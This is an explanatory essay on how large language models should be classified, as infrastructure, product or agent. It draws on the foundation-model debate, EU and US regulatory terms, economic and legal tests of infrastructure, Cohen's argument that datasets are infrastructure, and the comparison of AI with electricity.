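# Infrastructure, Product or Agent: How Large Language Models Should Be Described

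## What is being named: models, chatbots, agents and the terms already in use

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), trained on very large amounts of text. It takes in text and produces more text. Most people use one through a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, where they type a question and get an answer. The companies that train these models also sell versions that can work for hours on a task with little supervision, and they rent models to other businesses, which build them into search engines, games and programming tools.

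Because one technology is used in all these places, people disagree about what sort of thing it is. Some call it infrastructure, meaning a shared resource whose value lies mainly in the many other activities that use it. Others call it a product, which a company designs, sells and is responsible for. Others call it an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. Each word carries expectations from its other uses. The owners of a power grid usually have to serve everyone on fair terms, the maker of a faulty ladder has to pay for the injuries it causes, and when an agent does damage, people ask who instructed it and who should have been supervising it. Whether these expectations suit language models depends a good deal on which part of the system is being described.

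### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with a long phase called pretraining, in which the network learns to predict words. In one version, the developer hides part of a sentence and has the network predict what is missing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "I like ___ sprouts", the kind of exercise Google used to train its model BERT. OpenAI's GPT models predict the next word from the words before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more probable next time. The text itself supplies the answers, so nobody has to label anything and developers can run the exercise over a large part of the internet. This method is called self-supervised learning.

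Language models learn a lot besides spelling and grammar from predicting text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, could do many tasks passably given only a description in ordinary language. Bommasani and colleagues point out that OpenAI had neither trained the model for this nor expected it.

A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. It may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations with good answers, adjusting its parameters to make similar answers more likely. Then people or other models compare alternative answers, and a second round of training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also train the model on problems where software can check the outcome, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass its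 tests. The result is still a function from text to text, with different parameter values.

The chatbot is this model plus an application around it. The application displays and stores the conversation, and sends the earlier messages along with each new one because the model keeps no record between requests. It also adds instructions the user never sees, such as rules about tone or forbidden subjects. An agent needs one more piece of software. The developer describes some available actions to the model in text, and the model can then request one, such as running a search or a program. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished or somebody stops it. The model's parameters may be exactly the same in the chatbot and the agent.

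### One request, followed to the data centre

Suppose a programmer at a small firm pays a monthly fee for a coding tool. The startup that sells the tool rents a large model and has never trained one. The programmer asks the tool to fix a failing login test.

The tool combines this sentence with the startup's standing instructions, a list of permitted actions (open a file, edit a file, run the tests) and any of the firm's code that looks relevant. It sends all of this to a model provider's API, the interface through which outside software submits requests to a model and receives its output. The provider checks the startup's account, measures the text going in and out, and charges for it. The model runs in a data centre, often owned by another company, where specialised chips hold the parameters and compute the output a fragment of a word at a time.

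The model probably replies with a request to open a particular file, not with a fix. The tool opens the file, adds the contents to the bundle and sends everything to the model again. Next comes an edit, then a test run, and if the test fails, the tool sends the error message back in the same way. After perhaps thirty rounds the test passes, and the programmer sees a finished change to accept or reject.

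Each of the three names fits part of this story. The product is the coding tool the programmer bought, which has a brand, a price and terms of service. Infrastructure usually means the shared model service and the data centre it runs on. The startup depends on the API much as it depends on its web hosting, and thousands of other applications may use the same model and all stop at once if the provider's service fails. The agent is the loop of choosing an action, taking it and using the result. It has no single location, because the model selects each action and the startup's software executes it.

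These categories overlap, though. The startup buys the API under a contract, so the API is also a product, sold to a business instead of a consumer. Model providers also sell their own coding tools, in which case one company supplies the product, the agent and the infrastructure.

This arrangement predates the current tools. Bommasani and colleagues cited GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex model. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, described search engines, interactive games and résumé generators that relied on GPT-3 through its API.

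Policy writers call the whole arrangement the AI stack and usually count four layers. Narechania, in *The AI Technology Stack*, puts chips at the bottom. Nvidia holds more than 80 percent of the AI chip market, the Taiwanese company TSMC leads in manufacturing, and ASML supplies specialised tools for making the chips. The second layer is cloud computing, which consists of servers and networks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate it, and customers find it difficult and costly to switch providers. Models are the third layer, and applications such as ChatGPT are the fourth. Narechania sees a thriving market in applications, although some of the competitors also have businesses in the lower layers. Google, for instance, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells applications that use them.

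A customer can reach the model layer through an API or by downloading the model. If the startup downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, the request about the login test never goes to a model provider. The model's developer is then more like the publisher of a manual than the operator of a power grid, and the only infrastructure left in the example is the rented computers.

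### "Foundation model" and its critics

Researchers were arguing about what to call these systems before most of the public had used one. In August 2021 Bommasani and well over a hundred colleagues at Stanford University proposed the term "foundation model". They defined it as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that developers can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks.

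*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* finds fault with each of the existing terms it considers. It calls "language model" too narrow because the same methods worked on images, and it expects the approach to spread well beyond language. "Pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" described a technique and would not convey to outsiders how much the practice of building AI was changing. "General-purpose model" captured the many uses but, according to the paper, missed that the model is unfinished and has to be adapted before it is good for much. The word "foundation" conveys this because a foundation is laid first for other people to build on.

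Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, later described how Stanford's new research centre chose the name, through several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidates that included "platform model" and "inframodel". The comparison with infrastructure was therefore present from the start, and it remained in the winning name. Percy Liang, the centre's director, told Tech Brew (*At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, 2021) that foundations are "critical infrastructure that support a lot of things". Bommasani and Liang used the same comparison to explain both the appeal and the danger of reusing a few models everywhere. Work on making one model more reliable or less biased benefits every application that uses it, but a defect in that model also affects them all.

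The other half of the metaphor, the unfinished building, no longer fits as well, because a model trained as an assistant is useful to anyone who types into it, with nothing further built on top.

The Stanford group wrote that "we cannot characterize whether the foundation is trustworthy or not", and Liang called existing foundations shaky. Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, treated this admission as a reason to drop the word. They argued that a foundation, in the ordinary sense, is something dependable. Programmers can write a web browser because the operating system underneath stores and retrieves files with essentially perfect reliability, and they argued that language models offered no such reliability. In one of their examples, a thirsty person adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it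 and die.

Bommasani and Liang replied that foundations are not good by default, and that English speakers talk of shaky foundations without contradiction. They seem to be right about usage. Marcus and Davis's examples are also out of date, since they come from GPT-3 and BERT, and later models handle the grape juice example correctly. But Marcus and Davis's standard still matters, because a model can be extremely capable and still be less predictable than a file system. Anyone who compares models to operating systems has to account for that difference.

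Jitendra Malik (2021), a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, raised a different worry in *Response on "Foundation Models"*. He thought the name suggested a basis for all AI research, alongside logic or probability theory. He argued that language models could not be that because they learned without perceiving or acting in a physical world, and he called them "castles in the air", though useful ones. The disagreement was partly about what the name meant. Malik allowed that he might be attacking a stronger claim than the Stanford group intended, and Bommasani and Liang replied that they meant a foundation for applications and had chosen "foundation" over "foundational" precisely to avoid the stronger claim.

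Clarifying the definition does less to answer the political objections. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, whom Marcus and Davis quote, called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" because it presupposed that any future AI would need these models. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked whether "don't" was a possible answer to how they should be used. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told Tech Brew that the new name amounted to an attempt at erasure. Google had fired Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models, and someone who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history.

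Bommasani and Liang conceded that the new term might obscure earlier criticism. They thought it also gave that criticism more weight, because a flaw matters more in something that other things depend on. "Large language model" stayed in common use, so the break Whittaker feared was at most partial. Riedl's point is stronger. People who hear that something is a foundation may well ask what to build on it without first asking whether to build on it at all.

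### "General-purpose" and "frontier"

Lawmakers, unlike the Stanford group, had to decide which models a rule would cover. The term "foundation model" was little help. Gupta, Walker and colleagues complain in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) that people were by then applying it to any model whose training set seemed large to them.

The European Union settled on a term that Stanford had rejected. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act used the term "foundation models", but the Act as adopted in 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models". It defines these as models that show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems. The Act places extra duties on providers of models with what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the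 individual additions and multiplications a computer performs.

"Frontier" describes the most capable models of the moment. Gupta and colleagues trace the term "frontier model" to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and others, which used it for highly capable foundation models that might threaten public safety. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones appear.

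The United States used a third term, "dual-use foundation models", in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers of these models to report to the federal government, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. Its threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Gupta and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, which puts that model above the European threshold and well below the American one. They also note that the order's definition of "dual-use" was closer to what others meant by "general purpose", and they suggest that a term about usefulness would serve regulators better than "foundation" or "frontier". AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy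 Development and Use*.

In Washington, "frontier" has since become the working term. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious "frontier AI" bills before Congress in December 2026, one of them named the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. "Agent" has also entered official language, alongside the older term "foundation model". The federal Genesis Mission, a programme for scientific research, is to use "foundation models and AI agents", according to a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

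These legal terms classify models by breadth, computing power or danger. A frontier model can support the startup's API, a chatbot and an agent at the same time, so a regulator who has classified a model as "frontier" still has to decide who must be given access to it and who pays for any harm.

### "Super Intelligence"

The latest renaming is the most sweeping, though it has so far had the least legal effect. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Under the wording reproduced in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms in any applicable setting. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal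 agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the stated reason, which is that the new name better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology.

The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence already in the United States Code. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

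In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means something that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The definition in the Code is so broad that it plausibly covers a program that recommends films, which would now be called Super Intelligence under the order.

Agencies have followed the order unevenly. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language unchanged. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" in science, but Giella found "AI" still in half of the twelve Office of Science projects it listed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

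Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects the practical trouble to fall on organisations that must now handle both "SI" in federal documents and "AI" in statutes, state laws and their own contracts. That could change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact.

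## The case for calling language models infrastructure

Economists have no agreed definition of infrastructure, and writers on AI apply the word to different layers of the stack. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses it for the physical and organisational base that turns investment into working AI. In that sense, a language model is something infrastructure makes possible. Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* describes the industry from a competition regulator's perspective, with the large models themselves as the infrastructure beneath a crowded layer of products. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) uses the word for any shared resource that supports economic and social wellbeing.

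Whether language models are infrastructure depends heavily on the definition. Three definitions are exact enough to test. The first, from research on computer systems in the workplace, describes how people come to rely on a thing. The second, from economics, concerns where demand for a resource comes from. The third, from American law, covers businesses whose owners have unusual power over their customers.

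### Star and Ruhleder's eight properties

In the early 1990s, computer scientists built the Worm Community System, a shared digital library for about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny nematode worm. For *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) observed and interviewed more than 100 of these biologists in 25 laboratories. Most of them liked the system, but most never signed on, and many turned to the new World Wide Web instead.

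Star and Ruhleder concluded that something is infrastructure only for particular people, once it fits the way they work. A cook relies on the water supply without thinking about it, while a plumber works on the same pipes. They therefore asked *when* something is infrastructure, and listed eight properties of infrastructure.

| Property | Meaning | Do language models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other structures, technologies and social arrangements | Yes, inside search engines, office software and coding tools |
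| Transparency | It supports tasks invisibly, and nobody has to reassemble it for each one | Partly |
| Reach or scope | It extends beyond a single event or site | Yes |
| Learned as part of membership | Insiders take it for granted, and newcomers get used to it as they join | Probably, in trades such as programming |
| Links with conventions of practice | It shapes a community's habits, and they shape it | Yes |
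| Embodiment of standards | It plugs into other tools in a standardised way | Partly |
| Built on an installed base | It inherits the strengths and limits of what was there before | Yes, from the internet, data centres and the text of the web |
| Becomes visible upon breakdown | People notice it when it fails | Partly |

Schools are a good example of changing conventions. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a review of OpenAI's models, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbots have undermined the take-home essay as proof of what a student can do, and that teachers must move towards oral exams and supervised work.

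Language models are only partly transparent. "Transparency" here means that users stop noticing the thing, which is nearly the opposite of what lawyers mean by the word. The programmer with the failing login test may not know or care which model the coding tool uses. A person typing into a chatbot is more likely to notice the model. As Afridi and colleagues point out, small changes in wording can still change the answer a good deal, so careful users rephrase their requests and check the results, which drivers don't have to do to use a road.

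Language models only partly match infrastructure on standards because the provider controls the interface. A startup can write its software to a documented API, but the provider decides which version of a model a name refers to, whether to route a request to a smaller model, and when to retire a model. The startup's tool can therefore behave differently overnight even if nobody there has changed its code.

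Some breakdowns are obvious, while others go unnoticed. When access to a model stops, or might stop, people can see how much they depend on it. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) reported in June that India's reliance on foreign computing, software and AI platforms was drawing closer scrutiny as the United States extended its export controls from chips to the most advanced models. But when a model produces a fluent, false answer, nothing looks broken, and a false citation can pass through several documents before anyone checks it. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025), which applies the same eight properties to AI, warns that people absorb the influence of infrastructure into the background of their thinking, a warning that applies most strongly to errors nobody notices.

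Language models do well on this test overall, but the result differs between groups of people. A model is infrastructure for a startup that builds on it, but for the engineers who train it, it is the object of their work, and for someone who uses a chatbot once a year, it is hardly infrastructure at all. The test is also easy to pass. Star and Ruhleder's own examples of infrastructural technology include the file folder and the QWERTY keyboard. Passing the test shows that people have built their habits around a technology. That is a reason to study it, but regulating it would need further justification.

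### Frischmann's economic test

The legal scholar Brett Frischmann, in *Infrastructure* (2012), offers a definition with more direct consequences for policy. Most earlier work had asked how to get enough infrastructure built. Frischmann looked at the demand side, at what people do with it. In his account a resource is infrastructure if it meets three criteria:

1. People can use it non-rivalrously over an appreciable range of demand, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else.
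2. Demand for it comes primarily from downstream productive activities that need it as an input.
3. It can serve as an input to a wide range of goods and services, which may be private, public or social.

The first criterion gives different results for different parts of a language model. The weights (the trained parameters) are a computer file that can be copied without taking anything from the original, so they are non-rival. Computing time is rival, because a chip can handle only a limited number of requests at once. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between informational benefits, which use does not deplete, and the computing power and energy for which users compete.

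Frischmann's definition allows for this. Roads fill up at rush hour and are still infrastructure, because for most of the day another car doesn't slow the others. Similarly, one more user on a quiet night costs the provider of a model service little, but always something. If training costs F and each request costs c to compute, the average cost of n requests is F/n + c. Suppose, with invented figures, that training costs $1 billion and each request uses one cent of computing. Training then adds one cent per request over 100 billion requests and a tenth of a cent over a trillion, but computing still costs a cent each time. For an uncongested road, c is close to zero. A hosted model therefore meets the criterion less fully than a road does, and how much less depends on how cheap computing becomes.

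Chat creates a problem for the second criterion, since many people use a model directly and build nothing on it. *AI Neutrality* (2026) suggests one reply, because it treats a chatbot's application separately from its model. ChatGPT would then count as a downstream activity that uses OpenAI's models as an input, and all demand for the models would come from downstream. This is technically correct, but the same reasoning would make car engines infrastructure, because drivers get an engine only as part of a car.

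Frischmann's criterion for infrastructure requires that people use a resource mainly to produce other things. A landlord who drafts a lease with a chatbot is using it productively, as a haulier uses a road to make deliveries. Someone who asks it for a bedtime story or for company in the evening is consuming. Some consumption is compatible with the criterion, since people also take roads for Sunday drives. It is easy to believe that productive use predominates for a model sold to software companies through an API, but much harder to believe it for a companion chatbot.

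Language models meet the third criterion about as well as anything does, and the European Union's legal definition of a general-purpose AI model relies on the same feature. The kinds of output matter as well as their number. Frischmann (2005) argued that infrastructure often helps people produce things that benefit others who never pay for them. A volunteer who uses a model to fix a bug in free software, for example, helps everyone who runs that software. But the volunteer may be able to pay very little, and the model provider earns nothing from the wider benefit, so a provider that sets its terms only by what customers will pay has no reason to favour such uses. Frischmann concludes that open access to such a resource *may* be socially desirable when it encourages these activities. The "may" is important because the 2012 book's definition of infrastructure, which Yochai Benkler called "extremely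 expansive" in his review, is too broad to justify the same access rules for everything it covers.

### Why an open-weight model is different

Wide use alone does not make a technology infrastructure. Hogendorn and Frischmann (2017), in *Infrastructure and General Purpose Technologies*, observe that railways and the internet fit the common notion of infrastructure while steam engines and computers do not, although all four transformed the economy. They attribute the difference to how the technologies are supplied. The internet is a large shared facility that users have to stay connected to, whereas factories make computers one at a time for buyers to take away.

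Hogendorn and Frischmann call this continuing connection "tethering". The owner of a tethered service keeps power over its customers, because it can watch how they use the service, charge some of them more, and disconnect them. An engine maker can refuse to sell an engine, but after the sale it can do little to stop the buyer from putting the engine in a tractor.

This distinction settles most of the open-weight case. A model behind an API is tethered, while a downloaded model is much more like the computer, because its developer cannot switch it off. The same weights can therefore be infrastructure when a company hosts them for thousands of customers and an ordinary good when a firm runs its own copy. A downloaded model is sometimes still weakly tethered, since Hogendorn and Frischmann also count licences as a form of tethering and a developer can attach conditions to a download. Those conditions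 are harder to enforce on copies scattered around the world.

### Sitaraman's family of networks, platforms and utilities

A lawmaker can't use either of these tests to decide which companies should have special duties. American lawmakers have long experience with that question. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Ganesh Sitaraman (2026), a professor at Vanderbilt Law School, groups the businesses concerned as "networks, platforms, and utilities". The group includes railways, telephones, electricity and banking, and at various times it also included wharves, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. Sitaraman stresses that lawmakers reasoned by analogy, looking for a family resemblance, and never had a checklist for membership. He also identifies the features these businesses have in common.

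Infrastructure businesses tend to supply inputs to many activities, and they often provide essential services. Language models are plainly inputs to many activities too, but it is less clear whether they are essential. That depends on what a user could do without one.

Infrastructure operators also tend to sell services rather than goods, and a service is hard to get second-hand. If a mill refuses to sell flour to a baker, the baker can buy some from another of the mill's customers, but a traveller refused by a railway can't buy a journey that another passenger has already taken. Access to a hosted model is more like the journey. A coding startup that builds on a hosted model does resell access in a sense, but only while the provider keeps serving the startup. Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone who has a copy can usually pass it on.

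Finally, something usually limits competition. Sitaraman names four possibilities, of which a business need have only one:

- *Natural monopoly or oligopoly*, where one or a few firms can serve the whole market most efficiently. The high cost of training points this way for the most capable models. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly even under narrow economic definitions.
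- *Network effects*, where a service becomes more valuable as more people join. This is a weak fit. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, but a chatbot can answer a question just as well for its only user.
- *Functional monopoly*, where a firm has a particular set of customers to itself, perhaps because switching is expensive. This depends on how easily a customer can move to another model.
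- *Horizontal interconnection*, where firms in the same layer have to connect with one another, as national postal services do. Language models mostly lack this. OpenAI's models work perfectly well without any link to Google's.

Hosted frontier models are fairly similar to infrastructure, mainly because they are expensive and many activities use them. Smaller models and downloadable ones are much less similar.

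Sitaraman's account also brings out the difference between infrastructure and a public utility, which loose talk of "AI infrastructure" hides. Calling a resource infrastructure describes what it does for the people who use it. A public utility, for policy purposes, is a business with special legal duties, such as serving everyone at fair prices. Something can be one without being the other. The keyboard layout, for example, has shaped typing for generations, but nobody owes typists a legal duty. Showing that language models are infrastructure therefore does not by itself show that their providers should be utilities.

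### From shared dependence to shared rules

A separate argument has to connect the two. Put together from the work of Frischmann, Narechania and Sitaraman, it goes roughly like this:

1. Many activities use a small number of models as inputs.
2. Most of the people and firms involved could not build an equivalent model, and changing providers costs them something.
3. The provider keeps control of the model after customers have built on it.
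4. The provider's decisions therefore affect many people at once, including people who have no contract with it, and it has little commercial reason to take all of these effects into account.
5. Customers acting alone cannot repair a defect in the shared model or bargain away an unfair term.
6. Some rules should therefore apply to the shared model itself, in addition to any rules for particular applications.

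An example from scholarship supports the first and fourth premises. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) notes that few models are good enough for the most demanding analysis of cultural material, and that even fewer companies make them. A researcher studying online culture may use a popular model to analyse posts supposedly written by people, some of which the same model wrote. Using the best available model still makes sense for each project. The concentration is visible only across many studies, so no single researcher is well placed to correct it.

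The third premise describes how providers already operate. Afridi and colleagues call model quality a "metered utility" that companies buy and build products around, and they note that developers may end up relying on interfaces they do not maintain for critical parts of their work. They also point out that renting lets a startup build a product on a model it could never have afforded to train. The startup has to depend on a provider to do this, and a rule that made providers less willing to rent out their models would hurt the businesses it was supposed to protect.

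The second premise is the easiest to attack. If a startup can replace its model in an afternoon, competition among providers will achieve much of what rules otherwise would. Open-weight models strengthen this objection, though Narechania and Sitaraman think open-source development may be only an imperfect substitute for other competition because of how the industry is organised. The case for calling models infrastructure is therefore strongest for models with no close rival and for customers who have built deeply around one of them.

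Even if every premise holds, the argument would justify only modest duties, such as giving notice before retiring a model or reporting known defects to the businesses that rely on it. It does not by itself justify controlled prices or a duty to serve everyone.

### Cohen's case that datasets are infrastructure

The shared layer discussed so far is the model. In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, expects both models and the datasets developers train them on to function as infrastructure, and argues that regulators should consider the two separately.

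Cohen begins from the fact that a dataset has a structure, because somebody decided what to include, which categories to use and how to link the entries. Once enough people rely on a dataset, those decisions start to organise what they do. Someone who controls a road can control the traffic on it, but according to Cohen, control of the mapping data makes it possible to redirect people across a whole city and encourage them to visit some places and not others. She calls datasets on this scale "datastructures".

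The next step concerns the web as a source of training data. Large platforms designed their systems to produce material that holds attention and spreads, and they recorded which material did. Posts of that kind earned more views and prompted more like them. The resulting material is full of advertising and paid promotion. A model trained on it learns its patterns, to which Cohen traces two familiar faults. She calls them "simulation" (presenting invented information as fact) and "sociopathy" (producing amoral or antisocial content). She thinks developers put enormous effort into training such faults out of models and too little into understanding how they arose.

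Training data arguably fits Frischmann's definition of infrastructure better than models do. Any number of developers could use a dataset at once, and almost all the demand for datasets comes from downstream uses, since hardly anyone consumes one for pleasure. The fit is weakest on the third criterion, a wide range of uses, because datasets have that range only through the models trained on them.

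Cohen's account of the faults in language models is less secure than her account of the infrastructure. Engagement-driven data is a plausible source of conspiracy theories and abuse in a model's output. Invented facts, usually called hallucinations, have another source as well, because a model that has learned to produce likely text can produce a likely falsehood even if its training data contains no errors. Cohen accepts that some risk of simulation will always remain, but she also writes that more powerful models and more data are "virtually certain" to make both problems worse while the quality of datasets goes largely overlooked. The record on hallucination does not fit that prediction well. Afridi and colleagues report that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 give lower hallucination rates than for earlier models, though they do not say the problem is solved. Better data may be part of the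 reason, but outsiders cannot tell because the leading developers keep the details of their datasets secret. That secrecy supports Cohen's demand for disclosure whether or not her diagnosis is right.

### What utility law leaves out

Cohen thinks the case for treating AI as a public utility moves too quickly, partly because its supporters mean different things by the term. Some mean a kind of resource, such as a natural monopoly, some mean a set of legal rules, and others use it as shorthand for the whole arrangement by which governments give private companies incentives to provide something the public needs. Twentieth-century utility law in the United States relied mainly on controlling prices and requiring access, which can give customers fair treatment and the company an adequate return. Cohen agrees that both goals remain important, and she also supports wider access to data centres and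 computing power.

Cohen objects that this body of law usually leaves the company to decide what goes into the service and how to build the system. A regulated electricity grid can run on coal, nuclear power or wind, and a town can draw its water from a river or an aquifer. These choices have large public consequences, but a regulator concerned with prices and access rarely addresses them. In the United States, separate environmental laws such as the Clean Air Act limit what power plants can discharge. Cohen adds that companies sheltered by the older utility arrangements, which were designed to secure cheap inputs, have been among the loudest opponents of redesigning the system.

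The same gap would appear if a regulator treated a language model as a utility. The regulator could ensure that every startup got the model at the same price and speed, but they would all still get the same faults from its training data. Access rules can even make a design problem worse. Cohen's example is computing power. A programme that helps more developers use huge central data centres may increase competition between models, but it also commits more of the industry to a way of building AI that needs such data centres.

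Cohen's remedies therefore resemble environmental law more than utility law. She wants an enforced legal obligation on developers to disclose where their data came from and how they structured it, though not necessarily to publish the data itself. She also suggests that regulators could learn from the treatment of hazardous chemicals, which manufacturers have to remove from the supply chain when no amount is safe. Hazardous data would be much harder to identify than a poison, whose dose a chemist can measure, because people disagree about which posts are propaganda. A government with the power to decide could also abuse it. Cohen recognises this danger. She discusses China's promotion of training data that matches "core socialist values", and argues that democratic regulators must keep the quality of data separate from control of its content, but how they would do so is the least developed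 part of her proposal.

Sitaraman describes utility law more broadly than the version Cohen criticises. He includes reliability and universal access among its aims, and poor service among the abuses it exists to prevent. A regulator with that mandate could treat frequent invented facts as poor service and require the provider to reduce them. Such a requirement would cover a model's output but not the choices that produced it, so Cohen's criticism applies more strongly to data than to quality in general.

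Viewing infrastructure as a relationship also shows how a service can be unfair even when everyone gets it on equal terms. Star and Ruhleder point out that the internet does not support a blind person's communication without a Braille terminal, however good the connection. Cohen draws on research showing that large language models give too little weight to minority languages and cultures. Two customers can pay the same price for the same model at the same speed, and the one who works in English will get a better service than the one who works in a language with little text on the web. The provider would not have broken a fair-access rule, because it treated both customers alike.

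## Electricity, operating systems and other comparisons

People often argue about language models by family resemblance, as Sitaraman's lawmakers did. Somebody says that models are like electricity or an operating system, and listeners fill in the rest from what they know of power companies or Microsoft, though usually only part of it applies. In Equitable Growth's *Analogies for AI policymaking*, Sorelle Friedler and Marc Aidinoff recall US senator Ted Stevens, whom people ridiculed in 2006 for calling the internet "a series of tubes". They point out that the internet does run through cables in tubes, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding where to build more of them. The same comparison is misleading for questions about privacy or which posts a website should remove.

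The commonest comparisons for language models are with other technologies, though some scholars prefer print, markets or bureaucracies.

### "AI is the new electricity"

The slogan comes from the computer scientist Andrew Ng. Lynch (2017) reported a talk at Stanford's business school in which Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, said that electricity had transformed almost everything a century earlier and that he had a hard time thinking of an industry AI would not transform within several years. In a later Stanford talk, Ng explained that he meant AI was a general-purpose technology, useful for many things.

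Read that way, the slogan is a prediction about how widely people will use AI, and it has held up well. It doesn't imply that AI will be distributed through a grid or metered like electricity.

Ng's comparison of AI to electricity is in one respect better now than when he made it. In 2017 he also told his audience that AI had to be customised for each business, and that nobody could just download a package and apply it. Electricity comes out of the socket ready for any appliance. Language models come much closer to that, since a landlord and a programmer can use the same one without training it.

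In IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told representatives of the G20 economies that keeping AI out of a country would be about as bad an idea as keeping out electricity a hundred years ago, and that using it is "not negotiable". The columnist Ridyard (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, replied that electricity comes with many regulations and safety protocols. Altman had accepted that governments could regulate AI in different ways, so the two may disagree less than it seems.

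Both men also stood to gain from the comparison, because a government persuaded that AI is like electricity would need a supplier. Ng went on to run AI Fund and to found or chair several companies that build AI or teach people about it, and Altman sells AI directly.

### The grid and the meter

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, developed the comparison in more detail in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk he gave in June 2025. He likened training a model to building a grid, and running the model to supplying electricity over it. Customers pay per million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and they want quick responses, few interruptions and steady quality, much as they do from a power company. Several models had gone down in the days before the talk, leaving people unable to work, and Karpathy called this an "intelligence brownout".

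He also saw where the comparison fails. Software takes up no physical space, so a customer can have six model providers at once and switch between them through a service such as OpenRouter, whereas six power companies on one street would each need their own cables.

That difference matters for regulation, as Martin Greenberger of MIT had already noticed in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964). He argued that electricity producers were public utilities mainly because their equipment was very expensive and their distribution network was fixed in place and wasteful to duplicate. A company selling computing could use existing communication lines, so the second reason mostly did not apply. But Greenberger thought the enormous programs needed to run such a service might still favour a regulated monopoly. The cost of training plays much the same role for language models.

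Greenberger's remark that computing, "like electricity and unlike oil, is not stored" still applies. A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and some of them are idle at other times unless customers have work that can wait until night.

On March 11, 2026, Altman presented the comparison as a business model at an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock. According to the transcript in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he foresaw people buying intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter" and using it "for whatever they want to use it for". He said that if there were too little computing capacity, AI would go to the rich or society would have to ration it, and that the best remedy was to flood the market. This advice suits OpenAI, which needs money for data centres, and he gave it to people who finance them. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence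 Will Be a Utility* pointed out that the interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, sits on OpenAI's board.

Gizmodo also took the word "utility" as a tacit admission that governments would have to subsidise the industry. That inference seems to me too quick, since many utilities are funded by what their customers pay. In making the comparison, Altman did not mention the duties on price and access that utilities normally have. He said in the same conversation that society should set the rules for AI through the democratic process, but he did not say that those rules should resemble the ones for power companies.

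Many customers pay a flat fee with a usage cap, which is closer to a mobile phone contract than to an electricity bill. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) reports that OpenAI halved the usage allowance on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan and halved API prices for two of its models. Developers on the API pay for every token, while Pro subscribers pay $200 however much they use within the allowance, so OpenAI bears the cost of their heavy use.

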